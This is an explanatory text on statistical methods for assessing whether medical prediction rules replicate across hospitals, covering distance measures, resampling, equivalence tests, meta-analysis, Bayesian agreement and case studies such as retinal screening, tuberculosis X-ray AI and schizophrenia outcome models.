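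Other distances avoid the problem of exact matches. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the values in one dataset must move to turn it into the other, so nearly identical patients count as nearly identical. The assessor has to decide how to compare a degree of fever with a change in a blood result. Its estimates are also poor when there are many features. At the rate Sriperumbudur and colleagues derive, halving the error with 40 features would take about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as many patients. Halving the error of another distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, takes four times as many patients, regardless of the number of features.

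Even when the Wasserstein distance between two sets of predictions is small, a user who acts on a threshold may make very different decisions. If every predicted risk is 49% in one hospital and 51% in another, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.02, but a user with a threshold of 50% would treat nobody in the first hospital and everybody in the second. Total variation would detect this difference. For a rule that issues alerts, it therefore makes sense to calculate total variation on the alerts and outcomes, and to use other distances to look for differences in the features.

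### Subgroups and fairness

An average over a whole hospital can hide disagreements that cancel out. Parmigiani suggests applying each definition to groups of patients with particular features, and calls this local replicability. The next table divides the recruiter's errors by age, with 500 patients per age group in each hospital.

| | Errors in Hospital 1 | Errors in Hospital 2 | Difference in average utility |
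| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 65 or over | 90 | 30 | 0.12 |
| Under 65 | 20 | 90 | 0.14 |
| All patients | 110 | 120 | 0.01 |

The rule is replicable at ε = 0.1 for all patients together but not for either age group separately. It performs better in Hospital 2 for older patients and in Hospital 1 for younger patients.

Overall averages can also differ between hospitals when the averages within each age group agree. Suppose a user's average utility is −0.5 for older patients and −0.1 for younger ones in both hospitals. If 20% of patients are older in one hospital and 60% in the other, the overall averages are −0.18 and −0.34, and the difference comes entirely from the mix of ages.

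The assessor should choose the groups in advance, because someone who tries enough of them will find a disagreement. Small groups also have more sampling error. The groups must be defined by features known at the time of the prediction. Looking only at patients who turned out to have sepsis would leave out prevalence, which is also the problem with ROC analysis.

Parmigiani connects replicability to fairness in two ways. In one, the assessor treats groups of people as the studies, for example by comparing men with women instead of Hospital 1 with Hospital 2. If the groups' joint distributions are close, any user will find it difficult to use the rule to discriminate between the groups on average. More precisely, the limit derived above caps the difference in any user's average utility between the groups.

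Utility-based replicability has a weaker connection to fairness. Suppose the two invented hospitals were instead two ethnic groups in one hospital. In both groups, the rule would catch 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flag 10% of patients without sepsis, which many people would call fair. The doctor's average utility would still differ by 0.19 between the groups, because sepsis is more common in one of them. Parmigiani calls such variation "benign" when it doesn't come from a discriminatory use of the rule, but we can't tell from the utilities alone where it comes from. A higher prevalence might itself result from worse access to care.

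In the other approach, the assessor tests whether the rule's results for a protected group are consistent across hospitals. Consistency doesn't show that the group is treated fairly. A rule could miss half of sepsis cases among women and a tenth among men in every hospital and still pass the test.

*Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a summary of a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that fairness measures for medical models depend mostly on predictive performance and thresholds, with less attention to clinical utility, or what predictions are worth to the people involved. Parmigiani's definitions include utility, but it is the user's. A doctor may weigh the harm of a missed case differently from the patient, and Parmigiani suggests that the people a rule classifies could become a fourth role, alongside the modeler, the user and the assessor.

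## Telling real disagreement from chance

A rule's results will differ between studies even if it works equally well in all of them, because each study contains different patients. The definition of ε-replicability limits the largest gap between the observed results to ε, without adjusting for this chance variation.

Take a rule that is right for exactly 80% of patients everywhere, and test it on 500 patients per study. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a study's observed accuracy and the true figure, is

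√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.018

The difference between two such studies has a standard error √2 times that of a single study, or 0.025. A gap of 0.05 is about two of these standard errors, so chance alone will produce a larger gap about 5% of the time.

Ten studies form 45 pairs, and the definition depends only on the pair that differs most. The highest and lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, which here is 3.08 × 0.018 = 0.055. At ε = 0.05, the rule will therefore fail more often than not, even though its true accuracy is the same in every study. With 24 studies, the expected gap is 0.07.

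| Patients per study | Standard error | Chance that two studies differ by more than 0.05 | Expected gap among ten studies | Chance that ten studies fail at ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.028 | 21% | 0.087 | 96% |
| 500 | 0.018 | 5% | 0.055 | about 60% |
| 1,300 | 0.011 | 0.1% | 0.034 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | under 0.01% | 0.028 | under 1% |

Quadrupling the number of patients halves the expected gap. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with sepsis, so a hospital where 5% of patients have it would need 26,000 patients to supply 1,300 cases.

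### Resampling patients and studies

Parmigiani suggests several ways to measure this uncertainty with few extra assumptions. The simplest is to bootstrap within each study. For a study of 500 patients, a program draws 500 at random with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average utility. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the recalculated values approximates the standard error. If the studies are independent, the same draws give a standard error for the difference between any two of them.

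The method assumes that the sampled units are independent. If some patients have several visits, the program should draw patients instead of visits, or the standard error will usually be too small. The result also applies only to the chosen studies. It shows how much the figures for these ten hospitals might change with other patients, but not how well the rule would perform in an eleventh hospital.

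Parmigiani also proposes counting the share of resamples in which the rule is ε-replicable. This share is not the probability that the true results agree, because the observed results already contain chance variation and resampling adds more. For the rule that is always 80% accurate, with ten studies of 500 patients, on average only about 7% of resamples would pass at ε = 0.05, although the true gap is zero. Using the bootstrap for standard errors and intervals is safer.

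The **cluster bootstrap** draws whole studies with replacement and then draws patients within each one. It treats the studies as a sample from a larger population, so it can estimate how results might vary with a different set of hospitals. However, hospitals that volunteered because their records were in good order may not represent hospitals in general.

The method also needs a fair number of studies. With ten, each study is missing from about 35% of resamples (0.9¹⁰), so a single unusual hospital strongly influences the results. With two, half the resamples consist of one hospital drawn twice and contain no difference between hospitals. The most common misuse is to run the method on only two or three studies, which can still produce a precise-looking interval.

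The **study strap**, which Loewinger and others introduced in 2022, builds "pseudo-studies" by mixing patients from the real ones. A tuning parameter sets the amount of mixing, from almost none to complete. Parmigiani recommends the study strap when the boundaries between studies are uncertain, for example when an assessor has divided one large database by region and could have chosen larger or smaller regions.

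Mixing patients from different studies hides real differences between the studies. If a rule is 90% accurate in one hospital and 70% in another, pseudo-studies that take 80% of their patients from one and 20% from the other have expected accuracies of 86% and 74%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. If every pseudo-study has the same mix of patients from the two hospitals, the gap disappears. Parmigiani therefore advises using settings that keep the pseudo-studies close to the original data, and using them only to check how much the conclusion depends on where the boundaries between studies lie.

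### Shuffling the study labels

The assessor can use a permutation test to check whether the observed gap is larger than chance would produce if the studies did not differ. The assessor pools all the patients, shuffles the labels that record which study each came from, and recalculates the largest gap. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. In the example with ten studies of 500 patients, the gap would have to exceed about 0.08 to reach p < 0.05. This threshold accounts for the assessor picking the most extreme of 45 pairs, because each shuffle also uses the largest gap.

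Someone who instead tests each pair separately at the 5% level should expect about two "significant" differences even if the rule is perfectly stable. Parmigiani notes that corrections for multiple tests can help, but that they need extra care because the pairs share studies and so are not independent.

Shuffling assumes that patients are interchangeable between studies, which is a stronger condition than equal averages. If hospitals of unequal size have the same average utility but different spreads, the test can reject too often. The test is also invalid if patients have several visits each and the program shuffles visits rather than patients.

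The most common misuse is to treat a high p-value as proof that the rule replicates. Suppose a rule is 85% accurate in one hospital and 75% accurate in another. With 100 patients from each hospital, a test at the 5% significance level will miss this difference more than half the time. Smaller samples would miss it even more often, so an assessor who wanted the rule to "pass" could collect less data.

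Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million patients per hospital, accuracies of 80.0% and 79.8% differ significantly (p ≈ 0.0004), but few users would care about a difference of two patients in every thousand. Exact equality is the wrong hypothesis to test for most practical purposes, because no two hospitals are exactly alike and a large enough study will detect the difference.

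### Showing that a difference is small

To show that two results agree, the assessor has to rule out differences large enough to matter. Vijayakumar and Cheung (2019) adapted this idea from psychology in *Assessing Replicability of Machine Learning Results*. They worked with R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains, and distinguished three aims.

Replication studies can have three aims. The first is to test for inconsistency. Researchers reject the original result if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the original and the replication excludes zero. The second is to test for consistency. Researchers decide in advance on a region of equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, and the replication succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside that region. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the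 procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the region. The third aim is to combine several replications into a more precise estimate.

Here is how the two tests work for accuracies near 80%, with an equivalence region of −0.05 to 0.05.

| Patients per hospital | Observed difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
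| 500 | 0.01 | −0.040 to 0.060 | −0.032 to 0.052 | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | −0.015 to 0.035 | −0.011 to 0.031 | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.019 to 0.041 | 0.021 to 0.039 | Different, but equivalent for practical purposes |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.050 to 0.150 | 0.058 to 0.142 | Different, and not shown to be equivalent |

The inconclusive result in the top row corresponds to the National Academies' "indeterminate" zone. Under these tests, a difference can also be both real and unimportant, as it is with 10,000 patients per hospital.

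Proving equivalence takes a lot of data. A perfectly stable rule would pass this test only about 26% of the time with 500 patients in each of two hospitals, and about 98% of the time with 2,000 in each. If the claim covers ten hospitals, all 45 intervals must fit inside the region, and even with 2,000 patients per hospital, such a rule would pass only about 60% of the time. No correction for multiple tests is needed, because the claim fails if even one interval doesn't fit.

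Misuse usually starts with how people choose the range of differences they count as unimportant. Someone who sees an interval of −0.01 to 0.07 and then declares differences up to 0.08 unimportant has not tested for agreement, because they set the limit after seeing the result.

### What a new hospital can expect

Random-effects meta-analysis combines studies without assuming that their true results are equal. For AUCs, it assumes that

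observed AUC = true AUC in that study + sampling error

and that the true AUCs vary around a mean with standard deviation τ, the between-study heterogeneity. A fixed-effect analysis sets τ to zero.

A common way to estimate τ, the DerSimonian–Laird method, gives each study a weight wₖ equal to 1 divided by its squared standard error. Q is the weighted sum of squared distances from the weighted mean, and K is the number of studies. Then

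τ² = max[0, (Q − (K − 1)) / (Σwₖ − Σwₖ² / Σwₖ)]

If all the true AUCs are equal, Q averages K − 1, so the formula subtracts the variation that chance would produce. When every study has the same standard error, the formula simplifies to the observed variance minus the squared standard error. For example, if ten AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.057 and each has a standard error of 0.027, then τ = √(0.057² − 0.027²) ≈ 0.05.

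Suppose their mean is 0.75. The standard error of the mean is 0.057/√10 = 0.018, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.018, or **0.71 to 0.79**. This describes the average hospital. A hospital that is thinking of buying the rule needs a prediction interval for its own true AUC:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²) = 0.75 ± 2.31 × √(0.05² + 0.018²)

This interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.87. The multiplier t is above 1.96 because ten studies give only a rough estimate of τ. Under the same assumptions, there is nearly a one in five chance that the new hospital's true AUC is below 0.70. If the hospital then ran a test with a standard error of 0.027, its observed AUC could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.61 to 0.89.

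With a hundred studies and the same τ, the interval for the mean would shrink to 0.74 to 0.76, but the prediction interval would still run from about 0.65 to 0.85 because the hospitals really do differ. People typically misuse this method by quoting the interval for the mean as the range a new hospital should expect.

The method treats the hospitals studied as a sample of those where people will use the rule, and assumes that the true results are roughly normally distributed. With few studies, both assumptions are hard to check and the estimate of τ is poor. If only three of these hospitals had taken part, the formula would have given τ = 0 about one time in five, although the true value is 0.05.

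A few studies can leave the result of the next one very uncertain. The four health systems that tested Epic's sepsis model found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. An unweighted version of this calculation gives a prediction interval for a fifth system of about 0.65 to 1.09, which includes impossible values above 1. Using the log-odds of the AUC, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), avoids these and gives about 0.49 to 0.98. Although the study included more than 200,000 hospital visits, it provides only four data points for estimating the variation between health systems.

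The choice between fixed and random effects can also depend on how researchers measured performance. Vijayakumar and Cheung found that, for studies of the same population, random-effects methods worked best for cross-validated results, which come from repeatedly training on part of a dataset and testing on the rest. Fixed-effect methods worked best for results on separate test data.

A meta-analysis and a test of replicability can lead to different conclusions from the same data, because an average effect can be real but too weak or variable for a doctor to rely on in any one hospital. Parmigiani describes an analysis of 14 studies which found that the activity of a gene called CXCL12 helps predict survival in ovarian cancer. The gene was a significant predictor in only two of the studies on their own, so just one of the 91 possible pairs of studies consists of two significant results. Later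 biological research supported the combined finding, but Parmigiani thinks the same data would probably have counted against the replicability of a prediction rule based on CXCL12 alone.

### Probabilities of agreement

Alongi and colleagues get their probabilities of agreement from a Bayesian model, which estimates the average and the agreement together. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what is plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. A computer then draws thousands of sets of values from the posterior. The probability of any statement about these values is the share of draws in which it is true.

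Alongi and colleagues model the outcome y of person i in study s as

yₛᵢ ~ Normal(αₛ + βₛxₛᵢ, σₛ²)

where x is the variable of interest, αₛ is the study's baseline and βₛ is the effect of x in that study. The effects in turn come from a shared distribution:

βₛ ~ Student-t(3 degrees of freedom, centre β, scale τ)

The Student-t distribution has heavier tails than the normal, so one unusual study distorts the shared effect β less. The baselines and residual spreads have shared distributions of their own.

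The researcher sets a threshold ε and classifies each effect as above ε, below −ε, or too close to zero to matter. In each posterior draw, the program counts how many of the S studies fall in each class. The probability of overall agreement at level k is the share of draws in which at least k studies fall in the same class. The researcher also computes the probabilities that the studies agree with the shared effect, that one study agrees with a prediction from the rest, and that the shared effect itself matters.

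An example with two topics shows why they want more than an average. Each topic has two studies of 25 observations each, and ε is 0.1.

| | Observed mean | Variance of observations | Probability that the study's true effect exceeds 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic 1, study A | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Topic 1, study B | −0.11 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Topic 2, study A | 0.79 | 8.67 | 0.88 |
| Topic 2, study B | 0.39 | 4.33 | 0.83 |

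The probability that the shared effect exceeds 0.1 is 0.81 for topic 1 and 0.80 for topic 2, so the topics would look nearly equivalent in a meta-analysis. The estimates of τ are also similar, at 0.60 and 0.49. But the effects found in the individual studies differ in topic 1 and are similar in topic 2. Alongi and colleagues attribute the disagreement in topic 1 to imprecision in study B, and recommend another study to settle it. For topic 2, they say one might reasonably expect future studies to agree.

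That expectation is optimistic. Both studies in topic 2 are noisy, and two noisy studies can easily agree by chance. Their data also barely changed the estimate of τ, whose mean fell from 0.57 in the prior to 0.49 in the posterior. The expected variation between future studies therefore comes mostly from the prior.

Their application to real data shows two other ways to misread the results. They studied how a genetic variant affects the activity of a gene in 628 people from three ancestry groups of 531, 78 and 19. The probability that at least two groups agreed was 0.99, but it was already about 0.96 under the prior, because when three effects are sorted into three classes, at least two share a class unless each falls in a different one. The probability that all three groups agreed was only 0.43.

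The model also pulls the estimates for small groups towards the shared effect, which statisticians call shrinkage. The estimated effect in the African American group was 0.50 in the full model but −0.29 when the model treated the groups as almost independent. If that group had an effect large enough to matter, the probability that another group had one in the same direction was 0.90 in the full model and 0.22 in the almost independent version. Alongi and colleagues therefore advise reporting both versions, since some of the agreement between studies in the full model comes from shrinkage.

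**The model describes the effect of one variable on another, so applying it to a prediction rule's performance extends it.** The paper says that the framework can handle other models and parameters, but does not test it on accuracy, AUC or utility. An assessor could replace βₛ with the rule's true accuracy in each hospital and model the number of correct predictions directly.

The meaning of agreement would also have to change. In this model, effects of 0.9 and 3.0 agree if the threshold is 0.86, because both exceed it. The equivalent for a prediction rule would be that every hospital's accuracy exceeds some minimum, which is closer to validation than to replicability. Alongi and colleagues also mention examining the posterior distribution of the difference between the largest and smallest effects. This adapts more naturally to prediction rules, because an assessor could report the probability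 that the true gap between hospitals is at most ε.

With two hospitals, no pooling and a flat prior, the probability that the true difference in accuracy is within 0.05 is easy to calculate. If accuracies measured on 500 patients in each hospital differ by 0.01, this probability is about 93%. If they differ by exactly 0.05, it is about 50%, which is more informative than reporting only that the rule passed.

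### One set of results, many verdicts

Researchers have no standard way to decide whether results agree. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025), which uses "reproducibility" for agreement between a study and its replications, found 50 approaches in 49 large replication projects and nearly 100 papers on methods. Of these approaches, 37 are formulas or statistical models, and the rest include graphs, surveys and betting markets.

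About two-thirds of the projects used statistical significance as a criterion, 71% compared effect sizes, 29% included subjective judgement, and 18% used meta-analysis. Fewer than half clearly defined what they were measuring. Heyard and colleagues also cite a simulation study that compared several of the measures under different amounts of publication bias and found that none was best overall.

The replication rate can depend greatly on the criterion for success. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 151 claims (55.1%) replicated. Across the thirteen measures they used, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The median replication had a 99.6% chance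 of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so small samples are not the main reason for the failures.

Tests of prediction rules have the same problem. Here are five criteria that an assessor might apply to the four Epic AUCs, using the rounded figures.

| Criterion | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Every AUC is significantly above 0.5 | Pass |
| Every AUC is at least 0.80 | Pass |
| No two AUCs differ significantly | Fail |
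| The largest gap is at most 0.05 | Fail, with a gap of 0.10 |
| Share of pairs within 0.05 of each other | 3 of 6 |

These verdicts are all correct because the criteria test different claims. A vendor who chooses a criterion after seeing the data can nearly always find one that the rule meets.

### Counting replications hides how they differ

Reducing each study to a "yes" or "no" and reporting the percentage of successes loses information. In *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, Buzbas and Devezer (2026) analysed what such percentages can show when replications are inexact, as nearly all are. Laboratories differ in their people, equipment and procedures, so the probability of success may vary among them.

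Their strongest result comes from a model in which all m replications in a series share one probability of success, drawn at random from a population with mean μ. The quantity ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much this probability varies from one possible series to another. The variance of the observed success rate, as an estimate of μ, is

μ(1 − μ) × [1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m]

As m grows, the variance approaches μ(1 − μ)ρ instead of zero. With enough replications in the same series, we can estimate that series' success rate as precisely as we like, but not the average over all the series that might have been run.

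Suppose one finding has a mean success rate of 80%, another has 20%, and each is replicated 50 times. If the replications are exact, 95% of observed success rates will fall between 70% and 90% for the first finding and between 10% and 30% for the second. With ρ = 0.15, the ranges widen to 46–100% and 0–54%, so they overlap. In this model, 100 replications with ρ = 0.10 provide as much information about the mean success rate μ as 9 exact ones, and 274 provide as much as 10 exact ones.

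Buzbas and Devezer conclude that success rates can't reliably separate highly replicable findings from barely replicable ones. This conclusion and the sweeping claim in their title depend on an idealised model, which they say does not describe how replication projects work. In the model they consider realistic, each replication has its own independently drawn probability of success and yields one verdict. The variance of the success rate is then μ(1 − μ)/m, as for exact replications, and 50 verdicts are easily enough to distinguish 80% from 20%.

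Their realistic model does show that ρ can't be estimated from one verdict per study. If a rule passes in eight hospitals out of ten, it may have had an 80% chance of passing in each and failed in two by chance. Or it may reliably pass in those eight and fail in the other two. A hospital would want to know which, but the verdicts alone can't distinguish these cases.

They then examine Many Labs 4, in which 17 laboratories repeated a 1994 American experiment on whether thinking about death makes people defend their own worldview. One laboratory replicated the original result. Using effect sizes instead of verdicts, Buzbas and Devezer estimate ρ at 0.37, which would make it almost impossible to learn the mean success rate. The estimated ρ was lower among laboratories that had followed detailed advice from the original researchers (0.25, against 0.41 for the others), but the uncertainty was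 too large to show that the advice helped.

These estimates are probably too high. The 17 effect sizes had a standard deviation of 0.25. With about 93 participants per laboratory, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.21, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variance. Buzbas and Devezer acknowledge that the effect sizes are noisy, but they still count the noise as real variation between laboratories. Subtracting it with a random-effects model would give lower estimates.

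They still consider replication valuable for estimating the size of effects and how much these vary between settings, neither of which requires a verdict.

### What to report in place of pass or fail

Each study's figure should come with its confidence interval, the number of patients and the number who had the outcome. Readers with different tolerances can then reach their own conclusions, and later researchers can add new studies.

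The assessor should also report the largest gap between studies, with an interval that allows for sampling error, alongside the tolerance chosen beforehand. The data support agreement if the interval lies wholly within the tolerance, and disagreement if it lies wholly outside. If the interval crosses the boundary, the assessor should call the test inconclusive and estimate how many more patients a conclusive test would need.

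When there are enough studies, τ and a prediction interval are worth adding, with a warning if the number is still small. Anyone who reports a Bayesian probability of agreement should also report that probability under the prior alone and the result without pooling.

For the ten hospitals with a mean AUC of 0.75, the summary might read: "The true AUC varied between hospitals with an estimated standard deviation of 0.05. The mean was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.79), and the 95% prediction interval for a new hospital was 0.63 to 0.87." A new hospital that needs an AUC of at least 0.70 has a nearly one-in-five risk of falling short. It can weigh that risk against the cost of testing the rule on its own patients before buying it.

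## How published prediction rules fared in new data, and why

Before paying for its own test, a hospital can look at how other rules performed on new patients. The best-documented tests of medical prediction rules date from 2014 to 2024. The software they tested is now old, so their accuracy figures are out of date. But they report results separately for each place, which shows where a rule did worse and sometimes why.

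### Fourteen rules for ovarian cancer

In 2014 Levi Waldron, Parmigiani and others tested the 14 ovarian cancer rules, which predict survival from gene activity, on every suitable dataset they could find. According to Parmigiani, performance dropped in independent data even compared with cross-validated results.

The scores in independent data were also low. In 2017 *Decentralized Learning Framework of Meta-Survival Analysis for Developing Robust Prognostic Signatures* used Waldron's code to rebuild the same patient groups, leaving out one dataset because of a retraction, and compared a new rule with ten of the published ones and two other methods. It used the C-index, which is roughly the share of pairs of patients in which the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. Guessing gives 0.5. The older methods averaged between 0.55 and 0.61 across the datasets, and the new rule averaged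 0.62. A rule with a C-index of 0.6 puts two patients in the wrong order 40% of the time, which makes it a weak basis for treatment decisions.

### Seven retinal algorithms in Seattle and Atlanta

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) invited 23 companies to test their software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Five accepted under a promise of anonymity and sent seven algorithms. Each algorithm had to refer a patient for an eye examination if the photographs showed any retinopathy or were too poor to grade.

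The test used 311,604 photographs of 23,724 veterans. Parmigiani describes the study as prospective, but the photographs came from the archives of two VA hospital systems and dated from 2006 to 2018. The companies sent locked software that they had not trained or tested on these photographs.

The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84% when measured against the VA's original grades. Experts then regraded 735 visits without seeing the earlier grades. Measured against the experts' grades, the VA's graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%, and only one of the seven algorithms did about as well on both. Another algorithm missed about 26% of cases of the most advanced form of the disease, although all seven had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere.

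The two sites gave quite different results.

| | Seattle | Atlanta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 13,439 | 10,285 |
| Screening visits | 21,797 | 13,104 |
| Visits with retinopathy | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Visits with ungradable photographs | 16.2% | 2.5% |
| Positive predictive value, lowest to highest algorithm | 42–63% | 25–39% |
| Negative predictive value, lowest to highest algorithm | 78–91% | 91–98% |

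The negative predictive value is the share of unreferred patients who didn't need a referral. Lee and colleagues suggest that the predictive values may have differed because retinopathy was twice as common in Seattle, at 29.95% against 14.79% at the other site. Their table of grades doesn't support this, because both percentages include visits with ungradable photographs. Without those visits, the rates of retinopathy are nearly equal. Ungradable photographs account for about 14 points of the 15-point gap between the sites in the share of visits that needed a referral.

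The likely reason is that Seattle, unlike Atlanta, didn't routinely dilate patients' pupils. Atlanta's staff also had extensive training and retook poor pictures.

One estimate did not differ significantly between the sites. The three algorithms that detected moderate or worse disease about as well as the human graders were worth an estimated $15 to $18 per encounter if ophthalmologists would otherwise do the grading. But the formula multiplies the cost of ten minutes of a grader's time by the share of visits the algorithm doesn't refer. It has no term for missed disease, so software that never referred anyone would score highest. This flaw is less serious here because the three algorithms had already passed a check on sensitivity, but the similar estimates show only that the value of the labour saved was similar between the sites.

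Researchers have since turned to national screening programmes. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues evaluated several systems as a replacement for the first human grading in England's programme. England's programme produces more than 12 million images a year for people to grade, according to Glance's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026).

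### Three tuberculosis systems in Nepal and Cameroon

*Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection* (Qin, Sander and colleagues, 2019) tested three commercial systems, CAD4TB, Lunit and qXR, on X-rays of 1,196 people with symptoms of tuberculosis. A laboratory test of sputum determined who had the disease. Each system gives an X-ray a score, and a clinic chooses the score above which it sends people for the laboratory test.

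| | Nepal | Cameroon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic | Lung outpatients | General outpatients |
| People | 515 | 681 |
| Confirmed tuberculosis | 94 (18.3%) | 15 (2.2%) |
| Earlier treatment for tuberculosis | 18.6% | 3.2% |
| Cough, among people without tuberculosis | 87% | 40% |
| Median Lunit score without tuberculosis (0 to 1) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Median qXR score without tuberculosis (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.14 |
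| Median CAD4TB score without tuberculosis (0 to 100) | 48 | 44 |

With the two countries combined, the AUCs were 0.94 for Lunit and qXR and 0.92 for CAD4TB. An AUC compares pairs of people, one with the disease and one without. Most of the people with tuberculosis were in Nepal and most of those without it were in Cameroon, so about 53% of the pairs match a person with tuberculosis from the Nepalese lung clinic with one without it from a general clinic in Cameroon, a comparison neither clinic will ever have to make. The pooled AUC therefore partly measures how well the systems tell the two clinics apart.

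A quarter of the people without tuberculosis in Nepal had a Lunit score of 0.90 or more, while three-quarters of those in Cameroon scored 0.15 or less. A threshold that raises few false alarms in Cameroon would therefore raise many in Nepal. Qin and colleagues found that a single threshold performed differently at the two sites, and they recommend choosing one for each population. The difference makes sense because patients at a lung clinic often have other lung diseases, and healed tuberculosis can leave scars that resemble the active disease.

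Fifteen cases are too few to show whether sensitivity carried over to the new data. When the systems matched the radiologists in Cameroon, they detected 12 of the 15 cases, a sensitivity of 80% (95% confidence interval 52% to 96%).

Later studies collected data specifically to test the rules. In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,978 adults at three sites to test Google's system at two thresholds. Adults are an easier test than children, however. The 2026 review *Applications and prospects of artificial intelligence in the auxiliary diagnosis* describes a test of CAD4TB on X-rays of 620 children under 13, in which the AUC was 0.58, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised the AUC to 0.72 but produced a different rule.

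### Schizophrenia: a small signal that didn't travel

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used unusually clean data in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*. The data came from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs that used the same symptom scale and four-week follow-up and took similar measurements at the start. The 1,513 patients included 321 adults in a first episode of schizophrenia, two groups of 430 and 481 adults with chronic illness, 99 older adults and 182 teenagers.

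The team trained a rule on each trial's data to predict from 217 variables whether a patient would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and equals 0.5 for guessing.

| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the training patients | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
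| On each of the other trials | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Training on four trials, testing on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 occurred within the original trial, where cross-validation gave 0.60. The cause was overfitting, which means the rule learned chance patterns in its training patients. The remaining 0.06 may overstate the effect of changing trials, because the team used the same cross-validation to choose the best of 400 settings, which makes the 0.60 slightly too high.

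With 217 variables and as few as 99 patients, overfitting is unsurprising, and a rule with a few well-chosen variables might have done better. But small samples can't be the whole explanation, because the result was still 0.54 after training on four trials at once, with more than 1,000 patients.

Chekroud and colleagues offer other explanations: the patients may have differed too much between trials, the trials may not have recorded the information that matters (they had no data on social circumstances, for example), or outcomes may depend on how each trial recruited and treated people. The first explanation is the weakest, since predictions also failed between the most similar trials. Missing information seems more likely, because the rules captured so little signal even in the trials used to develop them.

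### What an average AUC of 0.86 hides

Most rules have not been tested this carefully. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,063 studies published since 2015. Only two were devoted solely to testing an existing model, while 336 developed a model and validated it on separate data. Of the 1,063 studies, 51 combined prospective or trial data with validation on patients from another place or period. The reviewers rated 90% of the studies at high risk of bias and none at low risk.

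The 451 studies that reported an AUC had a pooled average of 0.86, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.86. The prediction interval for a new study was 0.68 to 0.94.

| Field | Studies | Pooled AUC | I² | 95% prediction interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spine | 94 | 0.84 | 99.1% | 0.72–0.91 |
| Brain tumours | 172 | 0.87 | 95.6% | 0.59–0.97 |
| Epilepsy and functional surgery | 27 | 0.84 | 98.8% | 0.14–0.99 |
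| All neurosurgery | 451 | 0.86 | 98.6% | 0.68–0.94 |

I² is the share of the variation between results that sampling error can't explain. The prediction interval shows how much results differ, which people often mistakenly use I² to judge. When studies are large, sampling error is tiny, so even modest real differences push I² towards 100%. This is how spine surgery can have the highest I² in the table and the narrowest prediction interval.

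The prediction interval gives a range for the AUC that the next neurosurgery paper might report. It doesn't show whether any particular rule replicates, because the studies tested different models on different tasks, from recognising a mutation in a brain tumour (pooled AUC 0.91) to predicting who will be free of seizures after an operation (0.73). A surgeon who wants to know how a published rule will do in another hospital needs results for that rule from several hospitals.

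The pooled AUC was still 0.86 when Ghimire and colleagues kept only the 241 studies with external or temporal validation. This result also compares different models, so it doesn't mean that models kept their accuracy in new data. The ovarian cancer project could detect a drop because it ran the same rules in both kinds of data. Researchers may also be slower to publish a model that failed its external test, and the review found signs of selective publication, with very few AUCs below 0.70.

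The average also leaves out calibration, which the reviewers could identify in only 36.2% of the studies. A pooled AUC doesn't show how many alarms are false either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a 2026 test in which the AUC was also 0.86 over 31,951 hospital stays. At the chosen threshold, the model detected 62% of sepsis cases and gave six false alerts for every true one.

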